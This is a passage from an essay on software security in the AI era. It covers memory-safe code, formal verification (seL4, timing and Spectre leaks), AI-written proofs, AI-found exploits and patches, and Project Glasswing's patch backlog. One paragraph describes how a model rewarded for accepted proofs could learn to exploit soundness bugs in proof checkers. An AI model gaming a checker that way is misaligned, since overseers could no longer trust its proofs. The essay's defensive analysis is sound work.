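The one potential flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory manager, Scudo, would have made the flaw impossible to exploit, because Scudo places off-limits areas next to certain blocks of memory and a program that overflows into one crashes immediately. The crash also helped engineers notice the flaw, but Android's crash reports did not clearly identify it as an overflow, which slowed their response.

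Mythos Preview found a more worrying flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps different customers' systems apart on a shared cloud computer. Its developers had used a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in an unsafe operation. It let a malicious customer write into the monitor's own memory. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could easily crash the host this way, and could conceivably use the flaw as one step in a larger attack. The model failed to produce a working exploit.

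Carlini and colleagues did not name the program, but it was probably Firecracker, which Amazon wrote in Rust. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published the same day, describes a very similar flaw in Firecracker, and Anthropic (2026) includes that flaw in a public list of its models' discoveries. The list also includes a use-after-free in a Rust file of Suricata, an intrusion-detection program that combines Rust with C. These cases don't undermine the Android figures, but they show that a small amount of unsafe code can matter a great deal if it helps separate an attacker from everyone else.

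### Attacks that break no memory rule

Suppose Norwell's file server makes a preview of each upload by running an operating system command that includes the file's name. In a command injection attack, an attacker could choose a name whose second half the operating system would run as another command, such as one that creates an administrator account. Rewriting the server in Rust would not help, because the name fits in its block of memory and the program already uses its memory correctly.

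Memory safety doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic either. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found ways to log in to web applications without a password or second login code, and ways for outsiders to make themselves administrators. Memory safety also doesn't prevent configuration errors. The backup task that gave Norwell's intruder full control had too many rights, and writing it in a memory-safe language would not have changed that.

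The flaws that memory-safe code doesn't remove can be harder for automated tools to find. A memory error breaks a rule that applies to every program, so a standard tool can confirm it when the program runs. A faulty login check breaks only that application's rules, which a tool has to work out first. Memory-safe code therefore removes the flaws that AI attackers can confirm most easily, although Mythos Preview is already good at finding the others.

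### A ceiling on prevented break-ins

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigates break-ins at client organizations. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the following breakdown for 2025 cases in which investigators could identify how the intruder got in:

- **Exploits of software flaws:** 32%
- **Voice phishing,** in which an attacker talks someone into giving access: 11%
- **Prior compromise,** in which one group uses access that another group already had: 10%
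- **Stolen credentials:** 9%
- **Email phishing:** 6%
- **Other routes,** including malicious websites, insiders and compromised suppliers: 32%

Suppose memory flaws account for a share *m* of the exploits that intruders use for entry. If developers replaced all memory-unsafe code and the new code had no memory flaws at all, the largest share of identified entries they could prevent would be:

*R* = 0.32 × *m*

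Two counts of exploited flaws give a rough idea of *m*. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, examined 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and classified about 35% as memory flaws. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks the errors behind flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. It attributes 14 flaws to use-after-free, 12 to out-of-bounds writes and 6 to one type of buffer overflow. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), the analysis covered 182 flaws, so these 32 make up about 18%.

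| Evidence | Share of memory flaws | Resulting ceiling on prevented entries |
|---|---|---|
| Charrier and colleagues: 90 zero-days from 2025 | 35% | 11% |
| MITRE: 182 known exploited flaws | 18% | 6% |
| Mandiant: the three flaws that intruders exploited most in its 2025 cases | 0% | 0% |

MITRE's figure is probably somewhat low because it includes only the ten most important types of error, and other memory errors rank lower. The top ten account for 104 of the flaws. If memory errors were as common among the remaining 78, *m* would be 31% and the ceiling about 10%.

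Both counts also include flaws that attackers use only after they are inside, and count each flaw once regardless of how many intrusions it led to. This matters because Mandiant's three most exploited flaws were all in business software and none was a memory flaw. One was an authorization error in SAP NetWeaver, and another was an authentication error in Oracle E-Business Suite. The third, in Microsoft SharePoint, involved deserialization, in which a program rebuilds its internal objects from data it receives and can run an attacker's commands. Deserialization was also the most common cause among the exploited flaws that the security company Rapid7 (2026) tracked.

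Memory flaws matter more in attacks on phones and browsers. Charrier and colleagues found that use-after-free errors were a leading way to attack browsers and operating systems, while injection and deserialization flaws were critical in attacks on business products. They also attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups for the first time. So a journalist whose phone a government targets with spyware could gain much more from memory-safe code than Norwell would.

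The entry figures are also uncertain. In the 15% of cases that Mandiant records as a prior compromise or a break-in through a supplier, the original intruder may have used an exploit. If exploits were as common in those cases as in the other 85%, they would account for about 38% of all entries, and the ceiling with *m* at 35% would rise to 13%. For cloud services, the same *m* would give a ceiling of only about 2%, because exploits began just 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

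For organizations like Mandiant's clients, memory-safe code would not prevent roughly nine in ten of the break-ins whose entry method was identified, though other kinds of hardening could prevent some of them. In MITRE's top ten, three types of injection account for 34 flaws, slightly more than the three types of memory error. A program can avoid many injection flaws by passing commands and customers' text separately, so that the text is never run as a command. Removing both groups from the 182 flaws would raise the most that hardening could prevent from 6% of identified entries to about 12%.

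Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that CISA wants software makers to eliminate whole classes of flaws, and recommends that buyers ask which ones a maker has already eliminated. Norwell can't rewrite its file server, but it can ask this before renewing the license.

Even flawless software would prevent only the 32% of intrusions that began with exploits. Better login systems could stop some of the phishing and password theft, but Mandiant describes attackers who phoned help desks, pretended to be employees, and asked for password resets and changes to multi-factor authentication. Companies need rules for their staff as well as software to prevent this.

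### When attackers change routes

The reduction reaches the ceiling only if every attacker who can't use a memory flaw gives up. If a proportion *d* of those attackers get in another way, the reduction is 0.32 × *m* × (1 − *d*). With *m* at 35% and *d* at 50%, it falls from 11% to under 6%. At Norwell, a criminal who couldn't overflow a buffer on the file server might phone one of the two administrators instead.

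Attackers have switched routes before. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing became the second most common route. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the change to better automated defenses against phishing emails. Phone calls are harder for software to block because a live caller can respond to the victim's doubts.

Zero-days show a similar pattern. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in Charrier and colleagues' 2025 count, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. The number in operating systems rose from 33 to 39 over the two years to 2025. The total has stayed between 60 and 100 a year since 2021. Charrier and colleagues think browser hardening is working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, so part of the decline in browser zero-days may not be real.

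Switching methods can still slow an attacker down. A voice-phishing call takes a person's time, at least until AI can handle the conversation, while one exploit can work against thousands of servers. Hardening that forces criminals to make phone calls may therefore reduce the number of victims by more than the formula implies.

### Memory flaws after entry

An intruder with a stolen password often needs more privileges, and memory flaws are one way to get them. Mythos Preview found many memory flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's other defenses kept it from exploiting any of them. When it started as a logged-in user, however, it gained full control of the machine in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

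Carlini and colleagues also gave the model 100 known memory flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write a program for each that would give an ordinary user full control. More than half of the attempts succeeded. At Norwell, fixing the backup task's permissions would have closed the easiest route to full control, but an intruder with such a model could have tried a memory flaw next. Memory-safe code in the operating system could stop intruders at this stage however they got in, and the ceiling on entries doesn't include this benefit.

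AI could also raise the ceiling. Charrier and colleagues note that injection and deserialization often let attackers run commands reliably without the complexity of a memory exploit. That complexity may be one reason memory flaws are a minority in attacks on business software. Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. If models like it make memory exploits this quick to write, attackers will probably use them more often against the remaining memory-unsafe code, which would raise *m*.

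## What formal verification proves and what it leaves open

Memory-safe languages rule out a fixed set of errors in every program. Formal verification can go further because its users choose what to prove, for example that a login page never admits anyone without a valid password. A proof holds for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. But a proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, and it applies to a real computer only as far as its assumptions about that computer are true.

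### A bank transfer

A formal proof is a chain of logical steps showing that a program meets its specification. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows fixed rules.

Suppose a bank has a function that moves an amount *x* from a sender with balance *a* to a recipient with balance *b*. If *x* is greater than *a*, the function does nothing. Otherwise it subtracts *x* from the sender's balance and adds it to the recipient's. The bank's specification requires that a transfer never change the total amount of money and that no balance ever fall below zero.

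The first requirement is easy to prove. If the function does nothing, the total stays the same. Otherwise the new total is:

(*a* − *x*) + (*b* + *x*) = *a* + *b*

The second proof fails. The sender's new balance can't be negative, because *x* is at most *a*. But the recipient's new balance, *b* + *x*, can be negative if *x* is. A request to send −$100 passes the function's only check and takes $100 from the recipient, who may have just $50. The attempt has exposed a real bug, and no proof can succeed until the programmer makes the function reject negative amounts.

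After this repair, the checker accepts both proofs, but neither requirement restricts who can request the transfer. A thief who can call the function can move a customer's savings to another account without changing the total or making any balance negative. The bank needs a third requirement, that money leaves an account only at the request of someone logged in as its owner, though a thief with the owner's password would still meet it.

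The missing ownership check is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as a conflict with the implicit rules for how software should work. Formal verification can catch such a bug only after someone has made the rule explicit.

### The seL4 proof

seL4 is the operating-system core, or kernel, that Drexler cites. It controls memory and keeps other programs apart, so a flaw in it can undermine everything that runs on top of it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code always behaves as its specification describes.

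The proof has two steps. The first shows that an abstract description of the kernel permits everything a detailed design of it can do. The second shows that the detailed design permits everything the C code can do. The model lets other programs behave in any way, so the result also holds against malicious ones. If the assumptions are true, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with a buffer overflow.

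The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into general tools and methods, so Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only about six.

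Verification of the C code also uncovered 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that people using and adapting the kernel had found before that verification began in earnest. It also led to about 500 changes in the two higher-level descriptions, roughly half of them related to bugs. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the code now has exactly the bugs in its specification, but they reply that the specification is a third as long as the code and easier to reason about.

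Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program on some processors and to security properties such as preventing one program from changing another's data without authorization. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. Its developers have found small defects in the startup code, in their assumptions about hardware and compilers, and in versions with unverified features.

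The remaining assumptions appear in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | A programmer made a mistake in the code that enters or leaves the kernel |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Someone tampers with a chip, or a cosmic ray changes a value in memory |
| The startup code works (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel starts in a state the proof does not cover |
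| Devices with direct access to memory behave properly | A faulty driver causes a network card to overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every way that information can leak | One program learns another's secrets by measuring time |

Only the proof of confidentiality needs the last assumption, and seL4's developers know that it is false.

### Leaks through time

Suppose a login function compares an eight-letter password with the correct one, letter by letter, and stops at the first difference. A proof shows that it accepts only the correct password. But the function runs slightly longer for each correct letter before the first mistake. An attacker who can measure this can find the letters one at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't rule out this attack because its model of the computer leaves out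 running time.

Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, exploits a similar gap. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a check and runs the next instructions before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but some of the data it loaded stay in the cache, a small, fast memory.

A proof that a program protects a secret can be valid in its model while the secret leaks on a real processor. For example, a program might let customers read boxes 1 to 8 of its memory while box 9 holds a secret number. If an attacker asks for box 9, the program correctly refuses, but the processor may already have read the number and used it to choose another location to load into the cache. The attacker then times a read of each location, and the fastest one reveals the number. In a model where instructions run strictly in order, the program never reads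 box 9, so a proof in that model does not rule out this leak.

### A mathematical assumption that failed

Many security proofs also depend on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve. Proofs about digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key, depend on such a problem. If an attacker finds a fast way to solve it, a verified login program will accept forged signatures even though it works exactly as specified.

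HAWK was a candidate US standard for signatures that would withstand attacks by quantum computers. It used lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and its security depended on how hard it is to recognize that two lattices are the same shape seen from different angles. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance, for roughly $100,000. This reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to attack.

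Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but made it too inefficient to compete, so its designers withdrew it. One of them, Leo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the underlying mathematics did not fail. Three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a person reached similar results later the same week.

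The standards process caught the weakness in HAWK before anyone had deployed the scheme. A similar weakness in a widely used scheme would affect every program that relied on it, even programs whose code had been carefully verified.

### How verified systems hold up

DARPA, a US military research agency, tested verified software against skilled attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ran from 2011 to 2016. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, describes the tests in *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A red team first broke into an unmodified Boeing Unmanned Little Bird, a military helicopter, with about six weeks' knowledge of it.

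Researchers then rebuilt the helicopter's software on seL4 and divided it into partitions. They proved that messages from the ground could reach the mission computer only through an authenticated and encrypted channel. The red team followed this work throughout, so it knew the design well. The organizers also gave it control of the camera's partition, where it could install any code.

The red team attacked the helicopter on the ground at the end of the second phase and attacked it again at the end of the third, in flight with two test pilots aboard. The team could crash the camera software, which the system restarted each time, but it couldn't disrupt the flight. The pilots couldn't tell that they were flying the modified version.

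This is strong evidence that proved separation can hold against experts who are already inside the system, but weaker evidence about other routes of attack, such as stealing the ground station's keys. Fisher thinks an attack through the hardware would probably still be possible.

CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs to find errors in how compilers translate them. In a passage quoted in work on seL4, the researchers report that, as of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith found no such errors, after about six years of processor time. The proof had not covered everything, though. Fisher recalls that the original version relied on a false assumption about the parser, the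 part that reads the source code, and that the developers later fixed the problem.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate work across several machines. None was in the protocols the developers had proved correct. Most were where verified code met unverified code, and the rest were in the specifications and verification tools.

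Verification therefore seems to work within its boundaries, which leaves attackers to look for weaknesses outside them, such as configuration mistakes. Amazon has proved the correctness of the program that decides whether its cloud customers' access rules permit a request, a decision the program makes more than a billion times a second. If Norwell kept its customer records in Amazon's cloud and wrote a rule that opened them to everyone, the program would correctly grant everyone access.

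### Proofs written by AI

Proofs have usually been much longer than the programs they cover. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. For the seL4 kernel, the ratio is about 27 to 1. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code, according to *PROMISE* (2026).

An AI service is well suited to writing proofs. It receives a program and a specification, stops when the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out, and needs no access to a live network. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream because the checker catches a model's mistakes.

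In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in a project with the verification company Theorem. In April 2026, *PROMISE* had still judged AI methods to be "far from scaling to large verification developments", a judgment that is now out of date.

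According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the libraries already had fuzzing tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. The researchers automatically turned these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. A compiled file with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat.

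Like Rust, these proofs deal mainly with memory errors, but they work on existing C programs. The maker of Norwell's file server could use them to rule out the file-name overflow without rewriting the server. In one case, Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving the 70,000 to 140,000 goals in seL4's verification would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in AI fees, at $12.60 per goal. If a proof engineer costs $200,000 a year, the 11 person-years of human work specific to seL4's proof would cost $2.2 million, so the saving would be modest. But the system in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) cost an average of about $1.20 per goal on a more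 demanding set of test problems. At that price, seL4's goals would cost $84,000 to $168,000. The true cost could be much higher, because those problems may still be easier than seL4's and the system did not solve all of them.

Large programs may be much harder. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that effort grows with the square of a program's length. If a reference program of *L* lines takes *P* person-years to verify, a program of *n* lines would take:

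*E* = *P* × (*n* / *L*)²

Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines of code. If effort grows with the square of program size, verifying a million lines would take 200,000 person-years, or 2,000 if AI made the work 100 times faster. If developers could split the program into 100 independent parts of 10,000 lines each, verifying the parts would take 2,000 person-years without AI and 20 with it, plus the work of proving that they fit together.

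The formula is based on very little data, most of it from seL4, and on proofs that a program does everything correctly. Proving only the absence of memory errors may scale better. The same essay gives 3 to 10 times as the most plausible speedup over the next few years without a major push. The results for 123 libraries suggest that this estimate was too pessimistic, at least for narrow properties.

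AI also makes soundness bugs in proof checkers a greater risk. Such a bug lets a checker accept a false statement, and a model rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to exploit it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to Lean-checked proofs, mentions a recent soundness bug in that checker. The essay *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that an AI model found soundness bugs in four of five popular verification tools, including Rocq, the checker for Anthropic's library proofs. These bugs don't show that any particular proof is wrong, and developers can reduce the risk by checking each proof with a second, independent checker.

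### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

If AI can write proofs easily, deciding what to prove may become the harder task. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that it already has. They work for a company that sells verification, but they cite independent studies. In one, AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. Nearly all were grammatically valid, but they matched the code only about 46% of the time. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the program Etcd keeps copies of its data consistent, it largely reproduced the specification from a well-known paper on the general method.

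A specification can also be true but useless. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI model had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model treated *x* as a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. A proof that the bank's transfers are safe could be useless in the same way if its conditions never occurred in practice.

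*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls the problem of specifying correct behavior enormous for existing software. Much of what a program should do is recorded only in old emails, bug reports and users' habits, and even the people who run it may not know all of it. In a reply, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala predicts that this will matter less over time, because designers can verify larger systems as a whole against simpler goals, and an end-to-end proof will catch mistakes in the specifications of internal parts. His example is an AI that redesigns an entire nuclear power plant instead of reconstructing the requirements of one old control program. This long-term approach is of little use to a company that needs to secure the software it has now.

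Some specifications are already simple. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

decompress(compress(*f*)) = *f*

Even this is incomplete, since a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, though that program would be useless rather than dangerous. Drexler argues that many security requirements are universal in the same way, because nobody wants software that crashes, hangs or lets intruders tamper with its data. Developers can prove these properties without asking what a particular customer needs, as Anthropic did for the 123 libraries.

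The optimists have the better case on universal requirements like these, which cover many of the flaws that let attackers take over a program. Rules about who may do what, however, depend on the organization. Norwell has to decide which employees may read a customer's customs papers, and whether a backup task needs an administrator's rights. An AI service could ask about unusual cases and turn the answers into a specification, but someone at Norwell would still have to notice a wrong answer.

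Proofs also need upkeep, because each new feature can break an existing proof or require a change to the specification. Customers may still not switch to verified software. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, yet it is far less popular than OpenSSL, which is unverified. Regulation may give buyers more reason to switch. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, reports in the seL4 Summit 2026 abstracts that the drafters of a European security standard for operating systems have accepted formal verification as a way to meet some of its requirements.

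## Whether AI services can find and fix flaws before attackers use them

Verified and memory-safe code can't quickly replace the software that companies already run, so defenders also have to find and fix its flaws one at a time. AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Attackers can use such models too, so finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it before attackers exploit it.

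### From a scan to an installed fix

Suppose an AI system finds the file-name flaw in Norwell's server before any attacker does. Going from the first suspicion to a repaired server takes seven steps.

| Step | What happens to the file-name flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | A model reads the server's code and suspects the routine that copies names | A candidate flaw |
| Reproduce | It sends an overlong name to a private copy of the server, which crashes | An input that proves the flaw is real |
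| Rate | It judges that anyone on the internet could take over the server | A severity rating |
| Patch | It adds a length check | Changed code |
| Test | It sends the same name again, then runs the maker's usual tests | A pass or a fail |
| Disclose | The finder privately reports the flaw to the maker, which reviews and releases a patch | A public update |
| Install | Norwell's administrators apply the update | A repaired server |

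The first five steps suit bounded AI services, and each can run on a private copy of the software without access to anyone's live network. The last two depend on people, because the maker has to decide that the patch is good enough to release and Norwell's administrators have to find a time to install it.

Programmers keep adding flaws, so the search for them has to continue, but it does not need an agent with a standing goal. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an operation called the "Defense Factory" that repeats these steps across the company's own systems. Its agents work in isolated environments that OpenAI creates for each run and then discards, and people review consequential changes. As the results improved, OpenAI gave the agents more of the work but decided separately what they were allowed to change.

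### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, evaluated AI systems on the steps from scanning to testing. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credit for language models.

The organizers built 53 challenges from real open-source programs and planted 63 flaws in them, most modeled on past flaws. Some challenges covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch. Last-minute submissions earned half as much, and inaccurate ones reduced the score. The organizers tested each patch against every team's triggering inputs.

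Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first announced 77% and 61% because it had counted 70 planted flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. The average patch in the final took 45 minutes.

DARPA put the average cost at $152 per successful task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be an input that triggered a flaw, a patch, a judgment about someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these, so one flaw could count several times. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure overstates the cost for a single system, because the seven teams were repeating one another's work.

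The contest was easier than ordinary security work in some ways. The scored challenges came with ready-made programs for feeding inputs to the code, which a defender might otherwise have to write. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer, with no language model, on the 63 planted flaws under ideal conditions, and it found 34. But the AI systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, often because the input had to follow a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form.

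Many failures were ordinary engineering problems. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, and another team lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software. The winner, Team Atlanta, got much of its lead because its system kept running.

The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, across 10 projects, and patched 12 of them, according to Zhang and colleagues. DARPA then offered prizes for using the same systems on important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

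### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch can stop a crash without repairing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the inputs that triggered the 63 planted flaws and asked them for patches. The first agent's patches passed all the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found that 20 of these patches (38%) were wrong. The second agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected 26 of them (46%).

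Some patches treated the symptom and left the cause in place. An agent might fix an infinite loop, for example, by stopping the program after a fixed number of repetitions. Other patches fixed only one route to the flaw. At Norwell, such a patch might check the length of a name when a customer uploads a file but not when the customer renames it. A patch could also change what the program did. One repair to an image library produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and the library's own tests didn't check those colors.

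The two agents' model fees for generating the patches came to $341. The manual review took two weeks of a person's time, which costs about $7,700 at a salary of $200,000 a year, more than 20 times as much.

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the error rates are probably much lower now. Better checking also reduces errors. Of Team Atlanta's patches, 84% were correct, and the more accurate systems generally tested a patch against several inputs that trigger the flaw, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model criticize the repair. OpenAI later reported rolling back 0.53% of the fixes its agents wrote, although that figure excludes bad fixes that nobody noticed.

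### Project Glasswing in May 2026

Project Glasswing, the program that gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, produced far more findings than the contest. Anthropic also used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results as of May 22:

- **Candidates:** the model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
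- **Checked:** outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of those 6,202.
- **Valid:** 1,587 of the 1,752 (91%) were real flaws.
- **Confirmed as serious:** 1,094 of the 1,752 (62%) deserved a high or critical rating.

Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source projects. The maintainers had patched 75 of these (14%). Not all of the 530 are among the 1,094, because Anthropic sent some reports unchecked to maintainers who had asked for them.

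The 14% was an early figure. If every patch took 60 days, Anthropic would have counted no patches for the first 60 days, even though maintainers would eventually fix everything. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes it, and most of that time was still left. Anthropic could also miss patches that maintainers released without an announcement.

But Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of labor. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure is probably too low because it was calculated before the slower repairs were finished.

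### What happened by November

By November there had been some progress, but much less than the end of the 90-day window might suggest. The table compares the May and November totals for flaws of all severities. The November totals are from Anthropic's public dashboard. The May totals are from Openwall's (2026) record of that dashboard, except for the candidate count, which is from Anthropic's own update.

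| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

New reports lower the share patched, so it helps to look only at the oldest ones. The 90-day window for the 1,596 reports made by May 22 had passed by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them after more than five months. Some of the reports needed no patch because they were duplicates or false alarms, and Anthropic may not know of some repairs. Still, the timing of the count doesn't explain most of the gap between reports and patches.

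Checking candidate flaws is another bottleneck. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 1,862 flaws to maintainers after such a review and another 3,225 without one. It lacked the capacity to report many other confirmed flaws.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in early September. The total therefore grew by about 208 in two months. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic found no more flaws.

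### Doubts about the findings

Schneier had been optimistic about AI and patching in an April essay, but he objected to the May results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He wrote that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data" that he did not understand. He criticized Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without details, and he denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models.

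Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial check, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code calculated from the full description) for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Anyone can recalculate the code once the description is public, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite an old finding to look better. But the fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, which was Schneier's main concern.

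The evidence on the model's ability is better. Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests a large improvement over Anthropic's previous model, but it doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with its competitors.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the project since April. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. He noticed a similar mismatch in September. The ledger is probably incomplete, because he found 442 CVE records, the standard public entries for known vulnerabilities, that he could trace to Anthropic. Even by the dashboard's count, most reported flaws remain unpatched.

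Garrity also shows that Claude exaggerates severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer with limited time who follows Claude's ratings may therefore spend about half of it on flaws that could have waited.

In October, Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by launching OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who sign up. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. Anthropic said that 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, particularly when they included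 a working exploit.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Stenberg received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still undecided.

Both results can be right. The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, across 48 projects, whereas Stenberg judged everything the model reported about one program. A maintainer also knows which inputs a program is supposed to trust. The model may correctly show that a bad configuration file crashes curl, for example, while the maintainer replies that anyone who can change that file already controls the machine. OSS Scanner lets maintainers explain such assumptions in advance, which may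 help. Anthropic recommends it only for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it won't relieve the most overworked teams.

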